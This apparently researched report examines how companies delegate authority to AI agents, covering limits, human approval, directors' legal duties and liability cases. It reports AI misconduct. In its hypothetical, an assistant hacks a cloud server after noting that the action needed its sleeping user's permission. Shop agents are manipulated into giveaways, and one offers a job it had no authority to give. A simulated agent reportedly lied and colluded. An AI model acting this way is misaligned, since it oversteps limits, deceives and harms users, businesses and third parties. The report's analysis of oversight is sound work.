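An agent may also be able to pass on its authority by starting other agents or hiring people. A new agent should never have more authority than the agent that started it, and its spending should count towards that agent's total. Hiring needs a stricter rule, because it creates legal duties to someone who may not know an AI made the offer. Luna did not tell job applicants up front that an AI would be their sole manager, according to SFist. Andon Labs employed the staff itself and guaranteed their pay.

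### Promotion, demotion and revocation

A promotion rule sets out in advance the track record an agent needs for each limit. Without one, the people who championed the agent will tend to see each good month as reason enough to raise its limit. The rule should also specify who decides and what counts as a failure, including errors that an employee caught.

Each increase in the limit should be modest, because the evidence comes from smaller orders. Three thousand clean orders under €2,000 would not justify a €20,000 limit, because large orders attract more fraud. The wholesaler could double the limit, wait until the system has handled a set number of orders near the new limit, and then review it again.

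Resetting the count of clean orders after every failure would make it far too easy for an agent to earn a higher limit. Suppose the limit rises after 300 clean orders in a row. An agent that makes a serious error on 1% of orders would reach 300 after about 1,940 orders on average, with about 19 serious errors along the way. Any decision to raise the limit has to take the full record into account, unless the agent has changed so much that its old results no longer apply.

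The limit should fall automatically after a failure. One failure in 300 orders lowers it from €2,000 to about €1,270, and the agent then needs about 170 more orders without a failure to return to €2,000, which takes four or five weeks. A change of model should also lower the limit, because the old orders then count for less. A serious error of a kind nobody had foreseen is a reason to suspend the agent until someone understands the cause, because the formula assumes that management knows what a failure can cost.

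Such a rule will sometimes demote a good agent because of bad luck. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 orders has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in any 300. But the wholesaler loses little by demoting a good agent, since an employee just approves more orders for a month, while keeping a bad agent at the higher limit can cost far more.

One named person should be able to revoke the agent's authority at any hour, by cancelling its access to accounts as well as switching off the software. The wholesaler should rehearse this and decide what happens to orders in progress. It also needs staff who can still place orders by hand. Dixon's model relies on the validated alternative always being available, but a company that has dismissed its purchasing team has only the agent. The wholesaler also needs to tell its suppliers about the revocation, because a supplier that has not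 heard may argue that an order placed afterwards still binds the wholesaler.

### Human approval as a limit

The employee who approved the agent's first 300 orders had formal authority over all of them, but real authority only over those they examined.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that laws requiring human oversight assume an ability to supervise that people often lack. He cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. This tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence against it is called automation bias. The experiment was small and put people under pressure that a purchasing clerk does not face, so it is weak evidence of how often a clerk would approve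 a bad order.

The clerk's problem is more likely to be boredom. Htin describes vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to spot anomalies while they passively watch a system. His example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its automatic throttle malfunctioned. The pilots were used to a reliable system and did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

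Approval tends to become a formality as the agent improves. If 2% of the agent's proposed orders contain a serious error, the employee sees one about every nine days. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, that becomes about every six months. Approving every order is then the right decision 99.9% of the time, and each refusal delays a delivery that a colleague is waiting for, so the employee will probably stop checking.

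The wholesaler can measure how well the check works by mixing test orders with known errors into the queue, with safeguards so that none reaches a supplier. An employee who catches 14 out of 20 has a catch rate of about 70%. If the agent's error rate is 1%, about three orders in 1,000 will contain an error that the employee misses, and the c/p formula allows approved orders of up to about €6,700. Even if the employee caught all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The wholesaler also learns little from the test about errors that the employee cannot see, such as a forged invoice that looks genuine.

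The employee can still take the blame when a check fails this test. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who ends up mainly absorbing the consequences when a system fails. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide.

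Htin argues that Uber gave one person a task that people do badly, and that most of the public and legal attention then went to that person. The driver had plainly neglected the job, and the argument does not require anyone to excuse that. Social workers who use predictive software face a similar problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, and also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. At the wholesaler, the employee's name is on all 300 approvals, but the managers who decided how many orders one person should check may not appear in the file.

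Htin proposes that courts treat a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in the approval role without designing the role around human abilities. He suggests "friction", such as having judges record their own reasoning before they see a risk score, and training in which people practise handling the system's failures. Friction takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but the wholesaler can make room for it by sending fewer orders for approval. An employee who reviews only the four most unusual orders a week has time to ring the supplier.

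For each approval, the wholesaler should also record what the employee could see and who set the workload. That record would help the directors with their duty to monitor the company, and the employee if an order went wrong.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment that tested many of these limits on a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

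In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without Claudius's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Staff talked it into giving out discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15.

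Feedback did not reliably help. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff, who qualified for the 25% staff discount. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A deployer that corrects an agent in conversation should not assume the correction will last, so any rule about discounts belongs in the checkout software.

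In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for each item, research prices on the web and collect payment before ordering. It still could not make payments itself, so a human had to check each purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic reports that one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, it had to check both with its research tools. Prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic. Better instructions and a separate agent for custom merchandise also helped. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and its employees were growing tired of haggling, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

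Adding an AI supervisor worked badly. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so any company that plans to have one AI agent check another should first test whether they make different mistakes.

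Some errors in the second phase had little to do with the amount of money involved. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The contract was worth $260, so a value limit would not have caught it. Claudius also offered a colleague a job as security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.

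Reporters from the Wall Street Journal then took over as customers and manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to a second-hand account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The wholesaler's 300 orders are poor evidence of how its agent would cope with an attack, because they went to suppliers who had little reason to attack it.

Luna, an AI agent running a shop, had much wider powers. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and had posted an employee's salary in a public channel. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for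 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written and forgotten. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told the New York Times that the experiment proved businesses should not give AI full control.

Newer models may fail in the opposite direction. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) reposts a TechCrunch summary of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, in which Claude Opus 5 reportedly "lied and colluded" its way to the best result so far. This is thin evidence from a simulation, but a profitable record could hide such conduct, and a cap on discounts would not prevent it. The wholesaler should therefore read a sample of its agent's messages to suppliers as well as count the orders that arrive.

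## What directors stay responsible for when they rely on AI

The wholesaler's board must approve any plan to raise the agent's limit and remove the employee who checks its orders. The directors probably know less about the agent than anyone else involved, which is normal because they can't do most of a company's work themselves. Company law lets directors delegate their powers, but they stay responsible for the result unless they meet certain conditions. Australia's Corporations Act 2001 sets out those conditions in detail, so suppose the wholesaler is an Australian company.

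### Who can hold a delegated power

Under section 198D, directors may delegate any of their powers to a committee of directors, a single director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. The delegate must follow the directors' instructions, and the delegate's acts have the same effect as the directors' own. The wholesaler's board could therefore give its purchasing manager the power to commit the company to orders up to a set value.

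Section 190(1) then makes each director responsible for what the manager does with that power. To avoid this responsibility under section 190(2), the director must have believed, on reasonable grounds and at all times, that the manager would act in keeping with directors' duties and the constitution. The director must also have believed, in good faith, on reasonable grounds and after proper inquiry if the circumstances called for it, that the manager was "reliable and competent" in relation to the power.

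In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026) reads the Act to mean that an AI agent cannot be the delegate, because it is not a person in law. Bell is Chief Justice of New South Wales, but he gave these views in a lecture at Melbourne Law School in May 2026, so they do not bind any court. He also declined to answer many of the questions he raised, because they might come before him as a judge.

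The delegate is therefore the purchasing manager, who uses the agent as a tool. Bell leaves open what happens when the agent does all the work. A court might decide that the board had in substance delegated to an AI, which section 198D does not allow, and then section 190(2) would not protect the directors. The wholesaler's plan moves in that direction. A manager who sets the agent's limits, reads its messages and decides the unusual orders is still using the delegated power, but one who only glances at a monthly total is barely using it.

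If the board installed the agent without putting anyone in charge of it, there would be no delegate, and the directors would answer directly under their own duty of care in section 180(1). Bell notes that a court applying that duty considers the company's circumstances, including any breach of the law the company might commit. The directors therefore have to consider harm to outsiders as well as bad orders, since the company may have to pay for both.

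### Applying the test to the 300 orders

Bell asks whether a delegate who uses AI must be competent at the task, at using AI, or at both. When the AI does most of the task, it is sensible to require both. The purchasing manager may have bought stock well for 20 years without learning that 300 orders without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1%, or that a new version of the model may behave differently.

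The law requires directors to have reasonable grounds for relying on an AI system, which is a lower standard than statistical proof. A director who has seen 300 orders without a serious error has reasonable grounds to let the manager continue as now, with an employee approving each order. But the plan would delegate a different power, to place larger orders that nobody checks first, and the agent has never done that.

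| Condition in section 190(2) | What the wholesaler has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, at all times, that the manager will act in keeping with directors' duties | Written limits on the agent's orders | A check on whether the agent splits orders to get round the limits |
| Reasonable grounds | 300 clean orders | Orders that the agent placed alone or above the present limit |
| Proper inquiry, if the circumstances call for it | Totals from management | The list of orders that the employee refused or corrected |
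| A reliable and competent delegate | A manager with long experience of buying | Evidence that the manager can supervise an AI agent |

The circumstances here do call for inquiry. The plan removes a safeguard, and the agent may soon have to move to a new model.

Before the vote, the directors could ask the manager for the refused orders and for the results of a trial in which the agent chose orders on its own but did not send them. They could ask how much the company might lose before anyone noticed a fault, and who can cut off the agent's access at night. Someone outside the purchasing team should check the figures, because the manager wants the plan to go ahead. The minutes should record the answers and the directors' reasons for choosing the new limit. Bell also suggests a standing policy requiring management to tell the board when it has used AI to prepare a report, how it checked the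 output and whether it considers the result reliable.

If the directors had asked all this and the agent later paid a fraudster, they could still show that they had reasonable grounds for trusting the manager. That would protect the directors but not the company, which would still bear the loss and have to honour orders that the manager had validly placed through the agent.

### Relying on reports and advice

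Section 189 applies when directors rely on information or advice but make the decision themselves. The information or advice must come from an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent, a professional adviser, a fellow director or officer, or a committee on which the director did not serve. If the director relied on it in good faith and after assessing it independently, a court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

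The presumption in section 189 covers only what a person gave or prepared. It could still apply if the purchasing manager used a chatbot to draft a report on the agent, but Bell thinks the director may also have to believe that the manager is competent to use AI responsibly. A director who asks a chatbot directly has no human adviser, so the presumption probably won't apply, though the director can still argue that relying on the answer was reasonable.

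Bell also doubts that a director can independently assess an AI's advice when nobody can see its data or reasoning. Directors cannot see an accountant's thinking either, which weakens the objection. They check whether the figures match the ledger, whether the reasons make sense and whether the accountant has been right before, and they can check an AI's advice in the same way.

Questioning a chatbot works less well than questioning a human adviser. Bell points out that a chatbot will answer confidently, then withdraw the answer as soon as someone challenges it. This change is little evidence of which answer was right, because the chatbot may only be agreeing with the director, whereas an accountant who changes her mind under questioning has usually found a mistake.

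### New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Delaware

New Zealand's Companies Act 1993 also makes the board responsible for what its delegate does. Under section 130(2), the board avoids responsibility only if it believed on reasonable grounds that the delegate would act in keeping with directors' duties, and monitored the delegate by reasonable methods, properly used. The section has no separate "reliable and competent" condition. New Zealand directors have to keep monitoring the delegate, whereas an Australian director might argue that careful inquiry at the start was enough until a warning appeared.

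The New Zealand rule suits AI better, because an agent can change after the board has approved it without anyone at the company doing anything, as when Google automatically moves requests from one model to another. The rule also raises the question of which methods are reasonable. Suppose the wholesaler's board reviews results every four weeks, or about 150 orders. If the agent's rate of serious errors had risen to 2%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one in those orders. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be only 14%. A four-weekly review is therefore likely to catch a sharp decline but miss a small one, and it works only if errors come to light within the four weeks. An approval step that staff have stopped taking seriously would probably not count as a method "properly used".

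In the United Kingdom, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgment. Directors may still delegate and take advice, but they must make up their own minds. In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), the English High Court said that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into giving up their responsibilities entirely. Bell thinks AI could have the same effect on a board because it sounds confident. Australia has no exact equivalent of section 173, but its directors also breach their duty if they blindly follow someone else's direction.

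Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the business judgment rule protects directors' decisions. Courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A claimant has to overcome that presumption before a court will examine whether the decision was good. Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, which the *Caremark* case established in 1996. They can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Such claims rarely succeed, because the claimant has to show bad faith.

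Australia's business judgment rule, in section 180(2), protects directors less. As the law stands, directors have to prove that they meet its conditions. They must have acted in good faith, had no material personal interest, informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. They must have reasoned about the decision, though their reasoning need not convince a judge. Bell considers it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use the defence.

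The wholesaler's directors could claim the protection for their vote to raise the agent's limit if they had weighed the evidence, but not for ignoring the results over the following year. According to Mondaq's *Governance Accountability After ASIC v Bekier & Ors*, the Federal Court of Australia has confirmed that the rule requires a conscious decision and does not cover continuing supervision.

### ASIC v Bekier

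The court did so in *ASIC v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the company regulator, had sued 11 current and former directors and executives of the casino group Star Entertainment over how the group handled money-laundering risks. On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care and diligence. He did not find the non-executive directors liable.

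Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executive directors could rely on Bekier and Martin to pass on serious risks, but neither of them did so. Some of the relevant information reached the board, but only in appendices or understated reports from the chief executive. ASIC could not show that the directors should have discovered the rest themselves.

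In June, the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000 and disqualified both from managing companies for several years. Courts have historically reserved penalties of this size for conduct worse than negligence, according to Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026) in *ASIC v Bekier*. Both executives appealed in July, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*, so the findings against them may not be final.

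If the same approach applied at the wholesaler, the person most at risk would be an executive who knew about six refused orders and told the board only about the 300 clean ones. The non-executive directors might be safer for having known less, which gives them less reason to ask questions. But under Lee's judgment, directors must inquire once they learn something that would make a prudent director suspicious, and they cannot rely on management for an important matter that belongs to the board itself. Lee also drew on *ASIC v Healey* (2011), in which the judge pointed out that a board can control the information it receives. The wholesaler's directors can therefore ask for the refused orders at any time.

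AI played no part in the claims against Star's executives, so Lee's comments on it did not decide the case and later courts need not follow them. They are still the first comments by an Australian court about AI in the boardroom, according to *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026). Lee came to the subject through the size of board papers, complaining that a modest bundle had turned into "an electronic publishing project" (Australian Institute of Company Directors, *AI and board reporting*).

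Lee accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He wrote that any use "should be controlled and transparent" and that boards should adopt formal policies instead of ignoring it. He added that ethical reasoning and judgment remain with the directors. Few boards seem to have publicly addressed this. In April 2026, Bell's researchers looked at the published board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies, and none mentioned generative AI.

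An AI summary might have drawn the directors' attention to the warnings in Star's appendices, or left them out. A director who missed a warning because the summary omitted it would probably be in a weaker position than Star's non-executives, who relied on two senior officers with a legal duty to report serious risks. A summarising tool has no such duty, and the director chose to use it.

### A chatbot's plan at Krafton

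In Delaware, a chief executive used AI for much more than reading his papers. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and agreed to an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the full amount at about $150 million of revenue. The contract left three executives in operational control of the studio and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for specified causes.

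The studio then prepared to release *Subnautica 2*, and internal projections suggested that the game would easily trigger the earnout. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared he had agreed to a "pushover" contract and consulted an AI chatbot to devise a "takeover" strategy. Krafton stopped the release by locking the studio out of its own publishing platform, and dismissed all three executives.

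Kim had already asked Krafton's legal team how to get out of the deal. As Bell recounts it, the lawyers warned him that dismissing the executives for cause would not end the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Under the contract, each departure would take only $1 million off the revenue that counted towards the earnout, so losing all three executives would reduce the payment by at most about $9.4 million. Kim turned to ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations and later deleted the chat logs.

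On 16 March 2026, the court held that Krafton had breached the contract. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026), extended the earnout period by 258 days. It left damages for a second phase of the case.

The sellers sued Krafton for breach of contract, so the court did not decide whether Kim had breached his duties to his own company. It treated the takeover as Krafton's conduct, although a chatbot had helped to plan it. Bell quotes a law firm's view that the case may illustrate how AI models tend to agree too readily with their users. That may be true, but Kim already wanted a way out, and the case cannot show whether a less agreeable chatbot would have stopped him. Kim would be in a weak position if he ever had to defend his decision as informed, because he had received professional advice and done the opposite.

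The chatbot's answers became evidence at the trial. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's exchanges with an AI tool may not be legally confidential if no lawyer is giving advice. The wholesaler's directors could also see their exchanges used as evidence. A director would be glad to see the exchange in court if they had asked a chatbot to find weaknesses in the plan for the purchasing agent, but not if they had asked only for arguments to persuade the rest of the board.

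### Should boards have to use AI?

Some scholars argue that directors could breach their duties by using too little AI. Bell reports that the law professor Andrew Godwin broadly supports a duty to use it. Patrick O'Malley bases his case on the business judgment rule, which protects informed decisions. AI has greatly increased what a board can find out about matters such as the value of a takeover target or the risk of a cyberattack, so O'Malley expects courts to ask whether directors used the tools available. Florian Möslein, who writes on AI in company law, thinks the duty to be informed may become a duty to obtain AI predictions.

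The argument that directors should use AI is strongest where a tool is cheap and the information matters. If AI could have found in public filings that a wholesaler's major supplier was about to collapse, the wholesaler's shareholders might reasonably ask why the board had paid that supplier in advance. Natania Locke and Helen Bird write that directors who refuse to use AI because they cannot judge its output independently may, by refusing, fail to act in the company's best interests.

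Bell thinks that requiring boards to consult all the information AI can reach would be too prescriptive. Boards often decide under time pressure, and they should ask whether they have enough reliable information. He cites a 1989 Delaware judgment in the *RJR Nabisco* litigation, which treated how much information to gather as itself a business judgment that courts are badly placed to make. A duty to use an unproven tool would also oblige directors to gather information of unknown quality.

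The two sides are fairly close. Godwin's argument on the business judgment rule concerns AI that assists directors while leaving the decision to them. Bell accepts that directors who want the rule's protection may increasingly benefit from consulting AI, especially when a decision involves large volumes of data. Requiring directors to consider whether a tool would help, and to have a reason for not using it, would satisfy most of both arguments. The wholesaler's board would still be free to reject a tool that had not yet been shown to work well.

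Martin Petrin, a company law scholar, expects a much bigger change, in which AI gradually replaces human directors until a single program does the whole board's work better than people can and then manages the company as well. Human boards have faults that software might avoid, such as skimming their papers or deferring to a dominant colleague. Deirdre Ahern, who has written on "robo-directors", agrees that AI could break up that kind of groupthink, but she warns that directors may just as easily start deferring to the AI.

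An AI system may already have held real authority over a board's decisions without formal authority. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. Vital was an observer with no vote, but the managing director said that the board had agreed not to make any investment without the algorithm's support, which gave it something close to a veto.

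Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche object that predictions like Petrin's commit the "tech nirvana fallacy" of comparing real human boards with an imaginary perfect technology. The law is also an obstacle, because Australia's section 201B allows only a person aged at least 18 to be a director. An AI cannot be a shadow director either, meaning someone the board has not appointed but whose wishes it habitually follows, because a shadow director must also be a person. A company can be a shadow director, and Bell asks whether the company that supplies the AI could be liable for the AI's influence on a board, but does not answer.

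Changing the definition of a director would be easier than replacing the penalties for careless ones. A court can order a careless human director to compensate the company or ban them from running another, but an AI has no money or career to lose. Compensation might matter less if an AI board made fewer mistakes, but boards make too few major decisions to show this quickly. At ten a year, an AI board would need 30 years to match the purchasing agent's 300 orders, far longer than developers keep a model on sale. A human director's record of major decisions is usually just as short, but a court can hold that director liable for a careless one.

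## Who answers to people harmed, and how the loss is shared

Even if the wholesaler's directors made proper inquiries and owe nothing personally, the company still has to deal with the people its agent harms. Suppose the wholesaler delivers some goods to the homes of shoppers who ordered from its retailers. The agent attaches the delivery list to the wrong email, and a fraudster gets the names and addresses. The shoppers have contracts with the retailers but none with the wholesaler, the system provider or the developer. They will probably turn to the wholesaler first, since it is the only one of the three they can easily identify. The wholesaler may be tempted to reply that it did nothing wrong and that the AI acted on its own.

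### Why "the AI did it" fails

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused the refund.

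According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the submission remarkable and said it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, a claim people often attribute to the airline itself. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

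Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, although he had no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answer was enough to show this, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

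The decision is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided the case on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but lost that point because it never produced them. An airline that produced its terms might have won. The shoppers on the delivery list would have a harder claim than Moffatt because they are not the wholesaler's customers.

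In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented the law as a response to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

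The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

A defendant can therefore use much the same facts in a different argument. The wholesaler could argue that nobody could have foreseen a purchasing agent sending the delivery list, though not that the agent, rather than the company, sent it. But a court would then examine what the wholesaler knew and which files it let the agent read, whereas the autonomy defence would have ended the case without that inquiry.

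AB 316 also creates no new right to compensation, so claimants still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. This can be difficult when the wrong requires intent. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over break-ins by its agents. Laws of that kind generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company that didn't know what its agent was doing may not meet that requirement.

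### When the agent's act counts as the company's

The law of agency determines when one person can commit another, called the principal. A wholesaler's human buyer has actual authority to do whatever the wholesaler has expressly or implicitly agreed to. The buyer has apparent authority to do whatever the wholesaler's own conduct leads a supplier to reasonably expect. Suppose the buyer has an internal limit of €2,000 but orders €5,000 of stock from a supplier that has often filled orders of that size. The buyer had no actual authority to place the order, but a supplier that didn't know about the limit can hold the wholesaler to it.

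These rules do not fit software well, because a legal agent must be a person. Dickinson Wright points to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This weakens the company's position, because it cannot claim that a tool exceeded its authority. Nearly every American state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no human reviewed it.

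An authority limit therefore protects the wholesaler from its suppliers only if software blocks the order or the supplier knows about the limit. The wholesaler could also write a right to cancel into its supply contracts. IMDA's working group gives the example of a company that has staff review an agent's purchases once a week and negotiates a right to reverse them within that week. With 38 orders a week and a limit of €2,000 each, the wholesaler could undo up to €76,000 of purchases. Suppliers may want a higher price in return.

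Vicarious liability fits even less well. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of senior lawyers and judges, set out its view of English law on this in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, but not for the tool itself.

The shoppers therefore have to find a careless person behind the agent, such as the manager who gave it access to the delivery list. If everyone at the wholesaler took reasonable care, the shoppers may recover nothing, though they would have won if an employee had carelessly sent the same email. This gives companies a legal advantage when they automate the job, which is one argument for making them strictly liable. Data protection law may give the shoppers a separate claim, depending on the country.

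The UKJT's statement does not bind courts, but its treatment of chatbots is close to the Moffatt decision. A court would probably treat what a chatbot tells visitors to a business's website as a statement by the business or on its behalf. To decide whether the business was negligent, the court should consider careless decisions in design, testing and deployment as well as the false answer. Someone who passes on text as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

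### Whose knowledge counts

Some claims depend on what a party knew. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA's paper discusses, involved a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine had not updated some security credentials, so its software lost access to outside prices. An algorithm belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

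Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can undo a contract if one side made a mistake and the other side knew about it. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote B2C2's algorithm. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have recognised it as a gross error.

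The Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court, so the ruling still stands there. But it concerned one doctrine and a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. IMDA's working group treats the ruling's application to AI agents as an open question.

Suppose a supplier's website lists a €40 part at €0.40 by mistake, and a wholesaler's AI agent buys 1,000. The developer trained the model, the system provider assembled the agent and the purchasing manager wrote its instructions, but none of them thought about this price. The supplier can probably cancel if the court asks what a reasonable buyer would have thought. If the court instead requires that a person knew about the mistake, the wholesaler keeps €40,000 of stock for €400, because nobody did.

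IMDA's working group saw problems with both approaches. Looking for the programmer's intention may let a company avoid responsibility because its agent behaved unexpectedly. Asking what was commercially reasonable leaves traders unsure which contracts will stand until a judge decides. Many agents write out their reasoning, which will probably become a third kind of evidence in these disputes. If the log of the €0.40 order contained the words "this looks like a pricing error", the supplier would present them as evidence that the error was known. Such text is an unreliable account of how the model reached its decision, but a company that kept the log and never read it would have trouble defending that in court.

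Deceit, which is liability for deliberately false statements, raises the same problem. The UKJT thinks a person is liable for an AI's false statements only if they knew enough about what it would say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. A manager who told the agent to invent cheaper rival quotes would meet that test. If the agent invented them without being told to, the supplier would probably have to argue negligence instead.

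### A vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Many of those employers had rejected him, and he alleged discrimination on grounds of race, age and disability. American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Because the agent under this theory is a company that can be sued, the court did not have to treat the software as a person.

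In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Dickinson Wright was still citing the earlier ruling in November 2026.

The theory helps applicants because one claim against a vendor can cover many employers' decisions. IMDA's working group asked whether system providers may now have to comply with employment discrimination laws, and whether it matters if the vendor acts as the customer's agent or only follows the customer's instructions. But the theory depends on statutes that name agents. The shoppers on the delivery list have no such statute to use against the wholesaler's system provider, so they would probably have to rely on negligence.

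### The assistant that broke into a server

IMDA's working group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant, an AI agent that uses a computer's screen and browser as a person would. Y warns in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Alice gives the agent access to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With each task, she tells it to ask her before making purchases, opening sensitive data or taking any other high-impact action.

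Alice asks the agent to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent cannot open her document because Z's service is down for maintenance, so it hacks into Z's servers. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. Other people's documents become public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its reasoning log, the agent identified the hack as a high-impact action that required Alice's permission, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

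The victims first have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. In Singapore, this depends on whether harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The working group generally agreed that careless work by any of the companies could foreseeably harm Z and the others. Closeness was harder to establish because Y had no dealings with the people whose documents Z stored, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to everyone.

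The group still argued for a duty, because companies sell these products for large-scale use and expect to keep fixing their weaknesses, and because a company with more control over the agent should have its potential victims in mind. Z may not need either argument to claim against Alice, since it hosts her document and presumably has a contract with her. The people whose data leaked are outside any such contract, and their losses are purely financial. English law allows negligence claims for such losses only in limited circumstances.

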